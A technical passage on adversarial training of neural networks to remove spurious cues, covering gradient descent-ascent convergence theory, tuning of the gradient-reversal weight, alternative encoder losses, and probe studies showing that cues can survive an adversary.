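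*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses the two-sided condition to prove global convergence for two-layer neural networks. With suitable random starting weights, alternating gradient descent-ascent reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The number of steps grows only with log(1/ε), where ε bounds the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof shows that training stays close to its starting point, where a wide enough network satisfies the condition. Earlier theorems assumed that the network's outputs remain sensitive to its weights throughout training, while this proof derives that from the network's width.

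The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. Leaving out the constants, 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs would call for a billion hidden units. The objective must also have a particular form:

$$I_1(F_\theta)+I_2(F_\theta,G_\omega)-I_3(G_\omega).$$

F and G are the outputs of the two networks. I₁ and I₃ must be strongly convex in these outputs, I₂ must be linear in each of them separately, and the activation functions must be smooth. Gradient reversal with a neural adversary does not meet these conditions, because the adversary applies further nonlinear layers to the encoder's output. Group DRO does not meet them either, because its loss is linear in the group weights but not in the classifier's outputs.

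The two-sided PL condition is not enough by itself. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructs a smooth game on a square that satisfies it and has a single critical point, the saddle point at the centre. Near the centre the game is

$$V=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2,\qquad\gamma\approx 0.253,$$

which is the penalised game from the start of this section, so players who begin there spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat bends the function so that the players travel around a closed loop forever. This happens for a whole region of starting points, not just for a few unlucky ones. A second construction makes the loss strongly convex in the classifier's number and still produces the loop.

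The loop is possible because the PL condition lets V curve the wrong way for a player wherever that player's gradient is large enough. In those regions, training can push the players away from the saddle point, which offsets the pull towards it elsewhere. Strong monotonicity rules this out because it requires V to curve the right way everywhere. Mourrat also proves that the PL condition guarantees convergence when training starts close enough to the saddle point. These results cover continuous training in which both players move at the same speed. Mourrat expects the same results for small discrete steps but leaves the proof to later work. Earlier proofs of convergence under the PL condition avoid the loop by making one player move much faster than the other.

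### Noise, and how fast the adversary should be

In practice each gradient comes from a batch of examples and is noisy. Suppose the noise in the penalised game has total variance σ² per step. With a fixed learning rate, simultaneous steps stop improving at an average squared distance of

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\mu-\eta(1+\mu^2)}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

Getting closer to the equilibrium requires a shrinking step size. If the step size at step t is η = 1/(μt), capped to keep early steps well below the stability limit, the squared distance from the current parameters to the equilibrium falls to about σ²/(μ²t), a last-iterate rate. For μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, reaching a typical distance of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps.

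Without the penalties, shrinking the steps is not enough to make the players converge. On V = xy, extragradient steps with independent noise in the trial-step and actual-step gradients level off at a mean squared distance of σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²) from the saddle point. This never falls below σ², because the pull towards the saddle point and the noise both shrink with η². The players do converge if the actual step shrinks while the trial step keeps a fixed length. Acuna and colleagues mention a method with two step lengths, by Hsieh and colleagues (2020), but do not test it.

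For more general games, the relative speed of the players becomes decisive. Consider

$$V=-\tfrac{c}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

For a fixed y, the classifier can lower V without limit by moving x far away, so there is no saddle point. But the adversary's best response is y = x/μ, which turns V into ½(1/μ − c)x². If c < 1/μ, this is smallest at x = 0, which therefore solves the minimax problem. Only the adversary's response pushes the classifier back toward this solution, so training fails if the adversary responds too slowly. If both players take very small steps and the adversary moves ρ times as fast as the classifier, the two eigenvalues add up to c − ρμ, so training converges only if ρ > c/μ. For c = 1 and μ = 0.1, the adversary must be more than ten times as fast.

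Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, determines the ratio for a large class of noisy games. The classifier's side can be any smooth function, and the adversary's side satisfies the PL condition with constant μ (here μ is 1/(2C) in the formula above). Let ℓ limit how quickly the gradients change, and let κ = ℓ/μ. Ha proves that the adversary's steps must be longer than the classifier's by a factor of order κ², and that with smaller ratios training can fail to find a stationary point even without noise. A much larger ratio only slows the classifier down. At the best ratio, the number of steps needed is of order

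$$\frac{\kappa^2\ell}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\kappa^4\ell\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where ε is the accepted size of the gradient that the classifier faces when the adversary responds optimally. If we halve ε, the part due to noise grows sixteenfold. A smoothed version of alternating training, from 2022, replaces κ² with κ and κ⁴ with κ², up to logarithmic factors. For κ = 10, this makes the part due to noise about a hundred times smaller.

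These rates are weaker than the last-iterate rate for the penalised game. Ha measures the squared gradient averaged over all of training, so the final classifier may be worse than the average suggests. A small gradient also does not mean that the classifier has reached a Nash equilibrium.

Ha's result makes a convergence proof in Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, look doubtful. Their system detects strokes from video and speech, and combines gradient reversal with group DRO to perform equally well across age, sex and posture. The proof claims that the encoder and adversary converge to a saddle point, with a mean squared error that falls like t^(−1/3). Among its assumptions is

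$$\eta_{\text{adv}}^{(t)}=o\big(\eta_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\big),$$

which means that the adversary's steps become negligible compared with the encoder's. The adversary is indeed the slower player, and the settings used in training match: a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for the adversary and 10⁻⁵ for the rest of the model.

This does not fit the rest of the proof, which calculates what the encoder minimises when the adversary is optimal. The adversary can stay close to optimal only if it keeps up with the encoder. If the encoder trains much faster, it learns to fool an adversary that hardly changes. Suppose the adversary predicts "red" whenever a feature is positive. The encoder can make the feature negative for red images and positive for green ones. The adversary is then always wrong, although the feature still reveals the colour perfectly.

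Regardless, the assumptions do not imply the conclusion. They require smooth, bounded losses with bounded gradients, and V = tanh(x) tanh(y) meets these requirements. Its only critical point is the saddle point at (0, 0), near which it behaves like xy. The assumptions also allow step sizes of 1/t for the encoder and 1/t² for the adversary. As with the shrinking steps of Wang and colleagues, this limits how far the adversary can move. Its gradient never exceeds 1, so it moves at most about 1.64 in total and cannot reach 0 from y = 2.

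The written objective also has a sign error. It makes the adversary maximise its own cross-entropy loss, which would train it to guess wrongly, although the next step of the proof uses the correct goal. Correcting the sign and making the adversary the faster player would bring the argument closer to Ha's setting, but Sha and colleagues would still have to show that the adversary reaches its best response to each encoder and that the encoder then converges.

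## Keeping the two players in balance

The convergence theorems depend on constants, such as the curvature of each player's loss, that nobody can measure for a large network. Practitioners therefore balance the players largely by trial and error. An adversary with too little influence leaves the cue in the encoder's output, while one with too much causes the encoder to discard features that the classifier needs.

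The workable range of λ can be narrow. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, trained a small network on simulated cosmic-ray showers to estimate each shower's energy. An adversary compared these showers with a second simulated set that stood in for real measurements. When the two sets differed only in the shape of the recorded pulses, any λ from 0.005 to 0.05 worked. When they differed only in how the signal weakens with distance, λ had to be between about 0.04 and 0.09. With both differences present, the range was 0.005 to 0.02, so a value tuned for the distance difference alone would have been too large.

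### The size and schedule of λ

Early in training the features are nearly random, and the adversary's gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raise λ gradually. If p is the share of training completed, their schedule is

$$\lambda(p)=\lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1\right).$$

Kharuk uses this formula, as does *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026), which adapts a brain-scan reconstruction method from adults to newborns. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses λ = p², chosen after trying this formula, a linear ramp and a constant 0.5. With λ_max = 1, the two curves compare as follows.

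| Share of training completed | Ganin and colleagues' ramp | Quadratic ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The older ramp is effectively a short warm-up followed by a constant. Its λ averages 0.86 over training, compared with 0.33 for the quadratic ramp. Switching from the older ramp to the quadratic one therefore cuts the total pressure on the encoder by more than half, even if the final value of λ stays the same.

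*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* shows the effect of the final value. The classifier labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and the adversary guesses which demographic group a post is about. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst groups in how well the words behind the classifier's decisions match the words human annotators marked.

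| λ | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 73.2 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 73.7 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 76.2% | 73.8 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 73.9 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 75.8% | 73.3 | 0.024 |

The gap halves between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, while accuracy stays within a point. The paper calls this a trade-off between fairness and performance, although performance improves up to λ = 0.5. Its appendix gives different F1 scores for the same experiment, which fall from 74.5 at λ = 0.1 to 73.3 at λ = 1. The differences are too small to tell whether a moderate adversary helps or slightly harms the classifier.

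In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tried a much wider range of λ. Their classifier labelled tweets as happy or sad, and the cue was the writer's dialect, African American or Standard American English. The dialect agreed with the label in 80% of the training tweets but only half of the test tweets. As λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, accuracy rose for both dialects and the gaps between them shrank. Above about 16, the classifier became more biased again.

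In Ganin and colleagues' equations, λ scales both the reversed gradient and the adversary's own learning, so if λ starts at zero, the adversary learns nothing at first. *ALIGN* (2026), a method for decoding speech from brain signals, separates the two. It scales the adversary's learning by λ and the encoder's reversed gradient by αλ, where α changes during training. The adversary can then learn from the features before the encoder starts training against it.

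### Gradient reversal pushes least where the cue is plainest

Suppose the adversary assigns "red" the probability q = σ(a), where a is its logit and σ is the logistic function. On a red image, its loss is −log q, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a is q − 1. This gradient has size 0.01 when q = 0.99 and 0.5 when q = 0.5.

The adversary's gradient is small on images where it already predicts the spurious cue correctly. This is fine for the adversary, which has little left to learn from those images. But gradient reversal passes the same small gradient, with its sign flipped, to the encoder, which needs to change most on those images. The encoder instead gets its largest gradients from images where the adversary already predicts incorrectly.

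There are two common ways to give the encoder a loss of its own:

- With flipped labels, the encoder minimises −log(1 − q) on a red image, as if the adversary's correct answer were "green". Goodfellow's tutorial describes the same change for the generator of a generative adversarial network.
- With a uniform target, the encoder minimises −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is lowest when the adversary is undecided.

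The adversary still trains on the true labels in both cases. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the encoder to lower the adversary's logit on a red image, before multiplying by λ. A negative number means the encoder makes the image look redder again.

| Adversary's probability for "red" | Gradient reversal | Flipped label | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
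| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

Suppose the encoder could move the logit directly, in steps of 0.1 times the push, while the adversary stayed fixed. Going from 99% to 55% would take about 1,020 steps with gradient reversal, 52 with flipped labels and 156 with a uniform target. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, do not solve the problem, because they rescale the sum of the label gradient and the reversed gradient. The reversed part stays just as small relative to the label part.

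Training the encoder with flipped labels is fastest, but it doesn't stop when the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%. Against a fixed adversary, the encoder would continue until red images looked green and green images looked red. Once the adversary relearned the code, it could read the colour as easily as before. A uniform target avoids this overshoot. If the cue values are not equally common, the target should be their actual shares, because an adversary with no information about an image will predict those.

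### Training in phases

We can train the two players in turns instead of updating both at every step. We train the adversary to convergence on frozen features, freeze it, train the encoder against it for a while, and repeat. Easley and Farquhar (2025) remark in an appendix to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that this worked better than gradient reversal when they trained language models, but they give no figures. They suspect gradient reversal did worse because the encoder needs large gradients on the very examples where the adversary's gradients are small.

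Training the two players in alternating phases would not by itself fix the small reversed gradient, because an adversary trained to convergence is more confident, which makes the gradient even smaller. Phases do make the adversary's predictions from the features more accurate, and they make it easy to give the encoder a different loss. But the encoder then takes many steps while the adversary is fixed, so overshooting becomes a bigger risk, and the uniform target looks like the safer choice.

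### Steps per player and relative learning rates

Taking more adversary steps for each encoder step brings the adversary closer to the best response assumed in deriving the encoder's penalty, but the adversary may start to memorise the training examples. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, tested this on generative adversarial networks with two image datasets. In one version, both players took one step at the same time. In the other, the discriminator took 100 steps for each generator step, at five times the learning rate. With one step each, the value of the game stayed about the same on training and test images. With 100 steps, the training and test values diverged after about 30,000 of the 100,000 iterations.

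Their theory supports the same conclusion. For losses that are strongly concave in the adversary's parameters, they bound how much worse the classifier's worst-case loss can be on new data than on the training data. The bound is better for simultaneous steps than for a fully optimised adversary if the adversary's steps are less than κ²/4 times as long as the other player's, where κ is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature that the analysis allows. Ha's convergence result, by contrast, requires the adversary's steps to be longer than the other player's by a factor of order κ². Only a narrow range of step-length ratios can meet both requirements, but both come from worst-case analyses, and a real game may work with a wider range.

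Giving the classifier too many steps can also do harm, as it did in experiments by Balcan and colleagues. Juneja and colleagues give each player five steps while the other stays frozen, but they do not test other numbers of steps for comparison.

Published studies differ on which player should have the higher learning rate. Han and colleagues set the adversary's to 3 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the main model's, while the image segmentation study described earlier sets it to five times the encoder's. Neither shows that its ratio is the best one. With Adam, changing the adversary's speed requires a separate learning rate. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so multiplying the adversary's loss by a constant barely changes its steps.

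### Capacity and smoothness of the adversary

An adversary needs enough capacity to find the cue, but it usually has far less than the encoder. Kharuk's adversary has one hidden layer of 32 units. Han and colleagues use a three-layer adversary with 256-unit hidden layers, on top of features from a frozen language model and two trainable layers.

A large adversary is less risky if its output can't change too abruptly. A gradient penalty adds a term to the adversary's loss that penalises steep gradients. Spectral normalisation, which Farnia and Ozdaglar apply to their discriminators, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

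Smoothness also eases the gradient-size problem. Suppose the features of red and green images form two tight clusters at a distance of 2, and the adversary's logit can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the two colours are equally common, its best logits are +1 for one cluster and −1 for the other, so it never gives either colour a probability above 73%. Its gradient has size 0.27 and still points in the direction that brings the clusters together, whereas an unrestricted adversary's gradient would be close to zero.

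A cruder safeguard is to limit the length of the gradient, which *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* caps at 1.0. This prevents sudden jumps but doesn't help when gradients are too small.

### Several adversaries that have to differ

Several adversaries may find traces of the cue that one would miss. But if they have the same architecture and the same data, they tend to learn the same thing. Han and colleagues therefore add a term to the adversaries' loss that penalises overlap between their hidden features:

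$$L_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\ne j}\big\|h_i^{\top}h_j\big\|_F^2.$$

Here h_i contains the hidden features of adversary i, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The term is zero if the features of different adversaries are orthogonal, but also if all the features are zero, so a very large λ_diff makes the adversaries too weak. The best value of λ_diff was about 5,000.

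The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten runs on the tweets. The gaps are differences in accuracy between the two dialects, in percentage points, on tweets labeled positive and on tweets labeled negative.

| Adversaries | Accuracy | Gap, positive tweets | Gap, negative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 |
| One | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 |
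| Three, independent | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 |
| Three, with the overlap penalty | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first adversary. Adding two more doesn't help unless the adversaries are required to differ from one another. With that requirement, both gaps shrink by about 4 points and vary less between runs. With ten runs per row, an improvement of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three made little difference.

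Kharuk tested two adversaries, one that read the features of the whole shower and one that read the features of each detector station separately. The station adversary did not help, and its best weight was zero. A station's signal depends on its distance from the shower, which that adversary had no access to, so it would have pushed the encoder to discard differences that the network needed to estimate the energy.

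### Old attacks and randomness

When the adversary produces examples, the classifier may forget how to handle earlier ones, which the adversary can then use again. Juneja and colleagues therefore train the checker on false steps from past versions of the generator as well as the current one. They do not test what happens without the past versions.

The example from Balcan and colleagues shows why it could help. There, a feature r averages 0.1, the adversary can shift it by 0.3, and the classifier's best weight equals the average of r. The weight kept changing sign because the classifier trained only against the latest attack. Suppose it trains on all past attacks equally instead:

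1. The first attack lowers r by 0.3, so the average is −0.2 and the weight becomes −0.2.
2. The second attack raises r by 0.3. Over both attacks the average is 0.1, so the weight becomes 0.1.
3. The third attack lowers r again. The average over all three is 0, and so is the weight.

From then on, each new attack changes the average less. After t rounds the weight is within 0.4/t of zero, its equilibrium value, so after 100 rounds it is within 0.004. The adversary still uses its full budget every round, but the classifier no longer adjusts to the latest attack alone.

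Another danger is that the generator keeps repeating one trick. Juneja and colleagues try to prevent this with a bonus for randomness (entropy) and a penalty for moving away from the starting model (KL divergence). They prove that a generator with the KL penalty gives every possible step some probability at its optimum, and conclude that it cannot collapse. If step b has the payoff U(b), the starting probability π₀(b) and both terms have weight τ, the optimum is

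$$\pi^*(b)\;\propto\;\pi_0(b)^{1/2}\,e^{U(b)/(2\tau)}.$$

With their setting of τ = 0.01, a payoff that is higher by 1 makes a step e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely. The other steps are possible in theory but would never occur in practice. If these terms do keep the generator varied, they probably do so by slowing its movement towards this optimum.

### Measured effects of the optimiser

Juneja and colleagues removed the entropy bonus and the optimistic gradient steps to see what each contributes. The table shows the accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter solver guided by the resulting checker.

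| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
| No optimistic steps | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Neither | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 78.4% |

Removing the two components separately lowers the score by 4.3 and 6.0 points, but removing both lowers it by only 6.8, so they partly do the same job. Whether the game is worthwhile also depends on them. With the ReST-MCTS checker, which trains on fixed data, the same solver scored 91.0%, 68.3% and 84.7% on these benchmarks. Without optimistic steps, the adversarial checker does worse on all three.

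Acuna and colleagues tested their Runge-Kutta steps on VisDA-2017, where a network learns to recognise objects from computer-generated images and is tested on photographs. With the original gradient reversal method, accuracy was 71.7 ± 0.7% for carefully tuned gradient descent with momentum and 73.8 ± 0.3% for second-order Runge-Kutta. They also used a larger batch size for Runge-Kutta, which may explain part of the gain. With a newer adversarial method, where they changed only the optimiser and its learning rate, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%. Training took 10,500 iterations instead of 29,500, but each Runge-Kutta step computes two gradients, so the number of gradients fell only to about 21,000.

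In tests on handwritten digits, Acuna and colleagues found that plain gradient descent was more stable than gradient descent with momentum. Adam was the least stable, diverging at learning rates above 0.001, its usual default. Kharuk also had trouble with Adam, which produced three times as much error on the target data as gradient descent with momentum. Kharuk attributes this to Adam rescaling each parameter separately, which amplifies the conflict between the label gradient and the reversed one. Unlike Acuna and colleagues, however, Kharuk found that momentum damped the oscillations. Han and colleagues used Adam for their tweet classifier and got consistent improvements. The best optimiser evidently depends on the task and the other settings.

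### What the loss curves can hide

A natural sign of success is an adversary that can only guess. If two cue values are equally common, its loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.69. Kharuk found that the adversary's loss settled at this value both when adaptation had worked and when it had failed. At least three situations produce it:

- The features no longer contain the cue.
- The features contain the cue, but the adversary is too small or too poorly trained to read it.
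- The encoder changes the code faster than the adversary can learn it.

A probe can separate the first situation from the other two. If the probe predicts the cue well, the running adversary's failure to do so was little evidence that the cue was gone. The test is worth repeating during training because a cue may disappear and come back.

The accuracy and loss that count as guessing also depend on the adversary's inputs. In the 200 images, the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, so an adversary that also receives the true label can name the colour with 90% accuracy without using the features, which gives a loss of 0.33. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be a perfect result for the encoder, while a loss of 0.69 would mean that the adversary had not learned to use the label. A loss above the guessing level usually means that the encoder has overshot and the adversary makes wrong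 predictions with high confidence.

Flat curves can also mislead. If the learning rate shrinks quickly, every curve flattens, even if the players are far from an equilibrium. In the Colored MNIST game with one player per environment, the average of the two heads repeats the same two values forever while the heads drift apart. It therefore helps to record the size of each player's parameters and updates along with the losses.

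### Choosing a checkpoint without test data

Ordinary validation data has the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a classifier that uses the cue scores better on it. In Colored MNIST, even holding out one of the two training environments would not help, since colour predicts the label better than shape does in both.

If the validation examples have cue labels, we can give each combination of label and cue the same total weight. A classifier that uses only colour then scores 50%, and one that uses only shape still scores 75%. This requires no data from the test environment, but the accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. If a group has 56 validation examples and the true accuracy is 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Taking the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would overstate the accuracy on that group by about 9 points if their errors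 were independent, and by less if, as usual, the checkpoints are similar.

Many studies avoid the problem by using data that a real user would not have. Acuna and colleagues chose their settings for the digits by accuracy on the target data, then reused them for the transfer in the opposite direction. In *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026) instead chose all settings by validation on the first collection of recordings, where they trained networks to recognise emotions before adapting them to a second. The table shows the average change in recall on the second collection, compared with no adaptation.

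| Method | Six transfers within English | Twelve transfers between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | −0.1 | −8.2 |
| Adversary also sees the classifier's predictions | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Classifier acts as its own adversary | +7.3 | +5.0 |

Gradient reversal worsened the result in ten of the twelve transfers between languages. The method in the last row has no separate adversary to keep in balance. It measures how confident and varied the classifier's predictions are on each collection. The classifier head learns to widen the difference in this measure between the two collections, and the encoder learns to narrow it.

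The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient reversal. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned the adversary weight for the other two methods, with values from 0.1 to 2 for the last one, but for gradient reversal they tuned only how fast λ rises. If they replaced the 10 in Ganin and colleagues' formula with that speed, even their slowest setting ends at λ = 0.46, about nine times the largest value that worked for Kharuk's pulse shapes. They then could not have kept λ low enough if the task had required a much weaker adversary.

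Kharuk proposes a rule that needs data from the new conditions but no labels for it:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the source data. If it reconstructs the new data equally well, do not adapt at all.
2. Train several networks for each value of λ, differing only in their random starting weights. Discard a value if more than 30% of its runs have over three times the source error of a network without an adversary.
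3. For each remaining value, measure how much the runs disagree in the distribution of energies they predict for the new data. Choose the value where they agree best.

The last step requires care because the runs also agree when λ is close to zero and the adversary has no effect. As λ increases, disagreement between runs rises to a peak, falls to a minimum where adaptation works, and rises again as training becomes unstable. The rule is therefore to choose the λ at the minimum after the peak.

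Kharuk compared possible signals in one case. Ranking the settings by agreement between runs put them in exactly the right order (a rank correlation of 1.0). Ranking them by how well a new classifier could use the features to tell the two data sources apart was much less accurate (0.3). Ranking them by how stable a single network's predictions were under small changes to the input tended to reverse the order (−0.4 to −0.7), because a network can be consistently wrong. Across all the cases in the study, choosing settings by agreement between runs gave errors within 25% of the best achievable.

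All of those cases come from one simulated detector and one small network. With a spurious cue, runs can also agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. In Colored MNIST, ordinary training would easily pass the agreement test because every run would follow the colour. The peak in disagreement guards against this only if the range of λ extends far enough for the adversary to stop the network from relying on the cue.

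## What goes wrong after training has settled

The classifier can still use the cue, or can have lost features it needs, even when both losses are flat and the adversary does no better than chance. Researchers found both problems by testing networks after training.

### Cues that outlast the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small recurrent networks on about 160,000 tweets each. Each network predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary guessed the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. They balanced the data so that a random guess about the attribute would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe on its features, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same training and test tweets.

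| Label and attribute | Probe, trained without adversary | Probe, trained with adversary | Accuracy on the label, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

In all four cases, the adversary's accuracy ended within about 4 points of 50%. In the first case it was 49.0%, but the probe reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% in a further test with new tweets.

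The leak was concentrated in certain tweets, so it may be more harmful than an accuracy a few points above chance suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the first experiment ten times. For 946 of the 10,000 test tweets, at least nine of the ten probes made the same prediction, which was correct for 776 of them (82%). Many of those tweets contained telltale spellings such as "Naw".

The adversary's failure proves little because of the direction of a simple bound. For any adversary that gives the cue the probabilities q(s|z), the average loss is

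$$L_{\text{cue}}=H(s|z)+\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s|z)\,\|\,q(s|z)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(s;z)\;\ge\;H(s)-L_{\text{cue}}.$$

The adversary's loss L_cue gives a lower bound on the information that the features z carry about the cue s, I(s;z) ≥ H(s) − L_cue. A low loss therefore proves that the features contain the cue. If the adversary can only guess, L_cue = H(s) and the bound becomes I(s;z) ≥ 0, which is always true. Ruling the cue out would require an upper bound, which no single adversary provides.

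For example, let the cue s be +1 or −1, let r be a random sign, and let the encoder output the two features r and rs. Each feature is independent of the cue, and no linear adversary can get its cross-entropy below that of guessing. But the product of the two features is s, so a small nonlinear network could predict the cue perfectly.

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the probe probably did better than the adversary because it could train on fixed features, while the adversary had to train on features that kept changing. Limited capacity cannot explain the difference, since the two had the same architecture.

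Strengthening the adversary gave mixed results. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 to 8,000 units reduced the probe's accuracy for gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but no larger size helped with race and sentiment. With the adversary's weight λ set to 5, the sentiment classifier learned nothing. Five adversaries with different starting weights reduced the probe's accuracy for race to 54.8%, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. Resetting the adversary at intervals or giving it a head start did not improve the results further.

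### More adversaries, and more flexible probes

Natural language inference provides a second test. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows that their wording correlates with the labels. For example, they often used negation to write a contradiction and often added a purpose to write a neutral hypothesis. A classifier can therefore predict many labels without seeing the premise.

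In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues used an adversary that predicts the label from the hypothesis features alone, which requires no labels for the cue. Test accuracy on the SNLI dataset fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But when they froze the encoder and retrained the hypothesis-only classifier, it did almost as well as one trained for that purpose from the start. Even on a random, untrained encoder, such a classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Much of the cue was in the pretrained word vectors, which the adversary could not change because they stayed fixed during training.

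In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) responded by using up to 20 adversaries at once. The table shows the best accuracy that any of 20 new linear probes reached using only the hypothesis.

| Number of features | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
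| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 1,024 | 66% | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

More adversaries helped most when there were many features, because the cue then had more places to remain. But no result came close to 34%, and the results depended on the kind of probe. With 2,048 features and ten linear adversaries, a linear probe reached 56% and a nonlinear one reached 66%, the same as a linear probe with no adversary. The linear adversaries had mostly hidden the cue from linear probes, as in the example with r and rs.

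Nonlinear adversaries lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy only to 62%. They left the linear probe's accuracy at 61%, higher than linear adversaries did. Since a nonlinear network can also represent linear rules, the nonlinear adversaries were probably harder to train.

Stacey and colleagues also tested whether removing more of the cue helps on other data. Over 13 test sets, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 points with 20. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two test sets on which the original model scored below 40%. Using 20 adversaries added about 0.6 points on the other eleven. It added 1.6 points on SNLI-hard, which contains only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, a statistically significant but small gain.

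### When the adversary relies on core features

The encoder learns to remove whatever the adversary uses. This works as intended only if the adversary uses the cue itself. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to predict the cue can also rely on core features, even when it gains no accuracy by doing so. Their conditions are favourable to a clean result:

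- The encoder is frozen, and cue and core features occupy separate coordinates.
- A linear rule that uses only the cue's coordinates predicts the cue perfectly.
- For the examples closest to that rule's boundary, a linear rule that uses only the core features would predict the cue correctly too.
- The probe is linear and maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

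Suppose there is one core number m and one cue number c. The label is the sign of m and the cue is the sign of c. Most examples lie at (m, c) = (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few lie at (−1, 3) or (1, −3). A probe that predicts the cue from c alone is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights m and c equally is also always right, and every example is √2 ≈ 1.41 from its boundary, which is the largest possible margin. A reversed gradient from this second probe would push the encoder against the core feature as much as against the cue.

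The damage is easiest to see in null-space projection, which involves no game and deletes the probe's direction from the features. In the example, it moves both common kinds of data point to (0, 0), so their labels can no longer be told apart. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to classifiers they had trained not to use the cue, on one synthetic and three real text datasets. These classifiers should have been unaffected, but repeated projections reduced all of them to guessing. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy was not safe either. On the synthetic data, with cue and label agreeing 80% of the time, changing the cue in a sentence already shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at that stage.

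Their result for adversarial training concerns the main classifier's margin. Suppose the rare examples lie at (3, −1) and (−3, 1) instead, and the encoder has to compress m and c into a single feature for a linear main classifier and a linear adversary. If the encoder keeps only m, the classifier's margin is 1. If it mixes m and c equally, the margin is √2, so maximising the margin favours the mixture. The adversary's accuracy is the same either way, because the feature's sign matches the cue in the common examples and is opposite to it in the rare ones.

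If 90% of examples are of the common kind, the adversary's lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.58 for the clean feature and 0.33 for the mixture. Gradient reversal would therefore still favour the clean feature, and could outweigh the mixture's larger margin if λ were high enough. In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, unlike in this example, the loss also favours the mixture.

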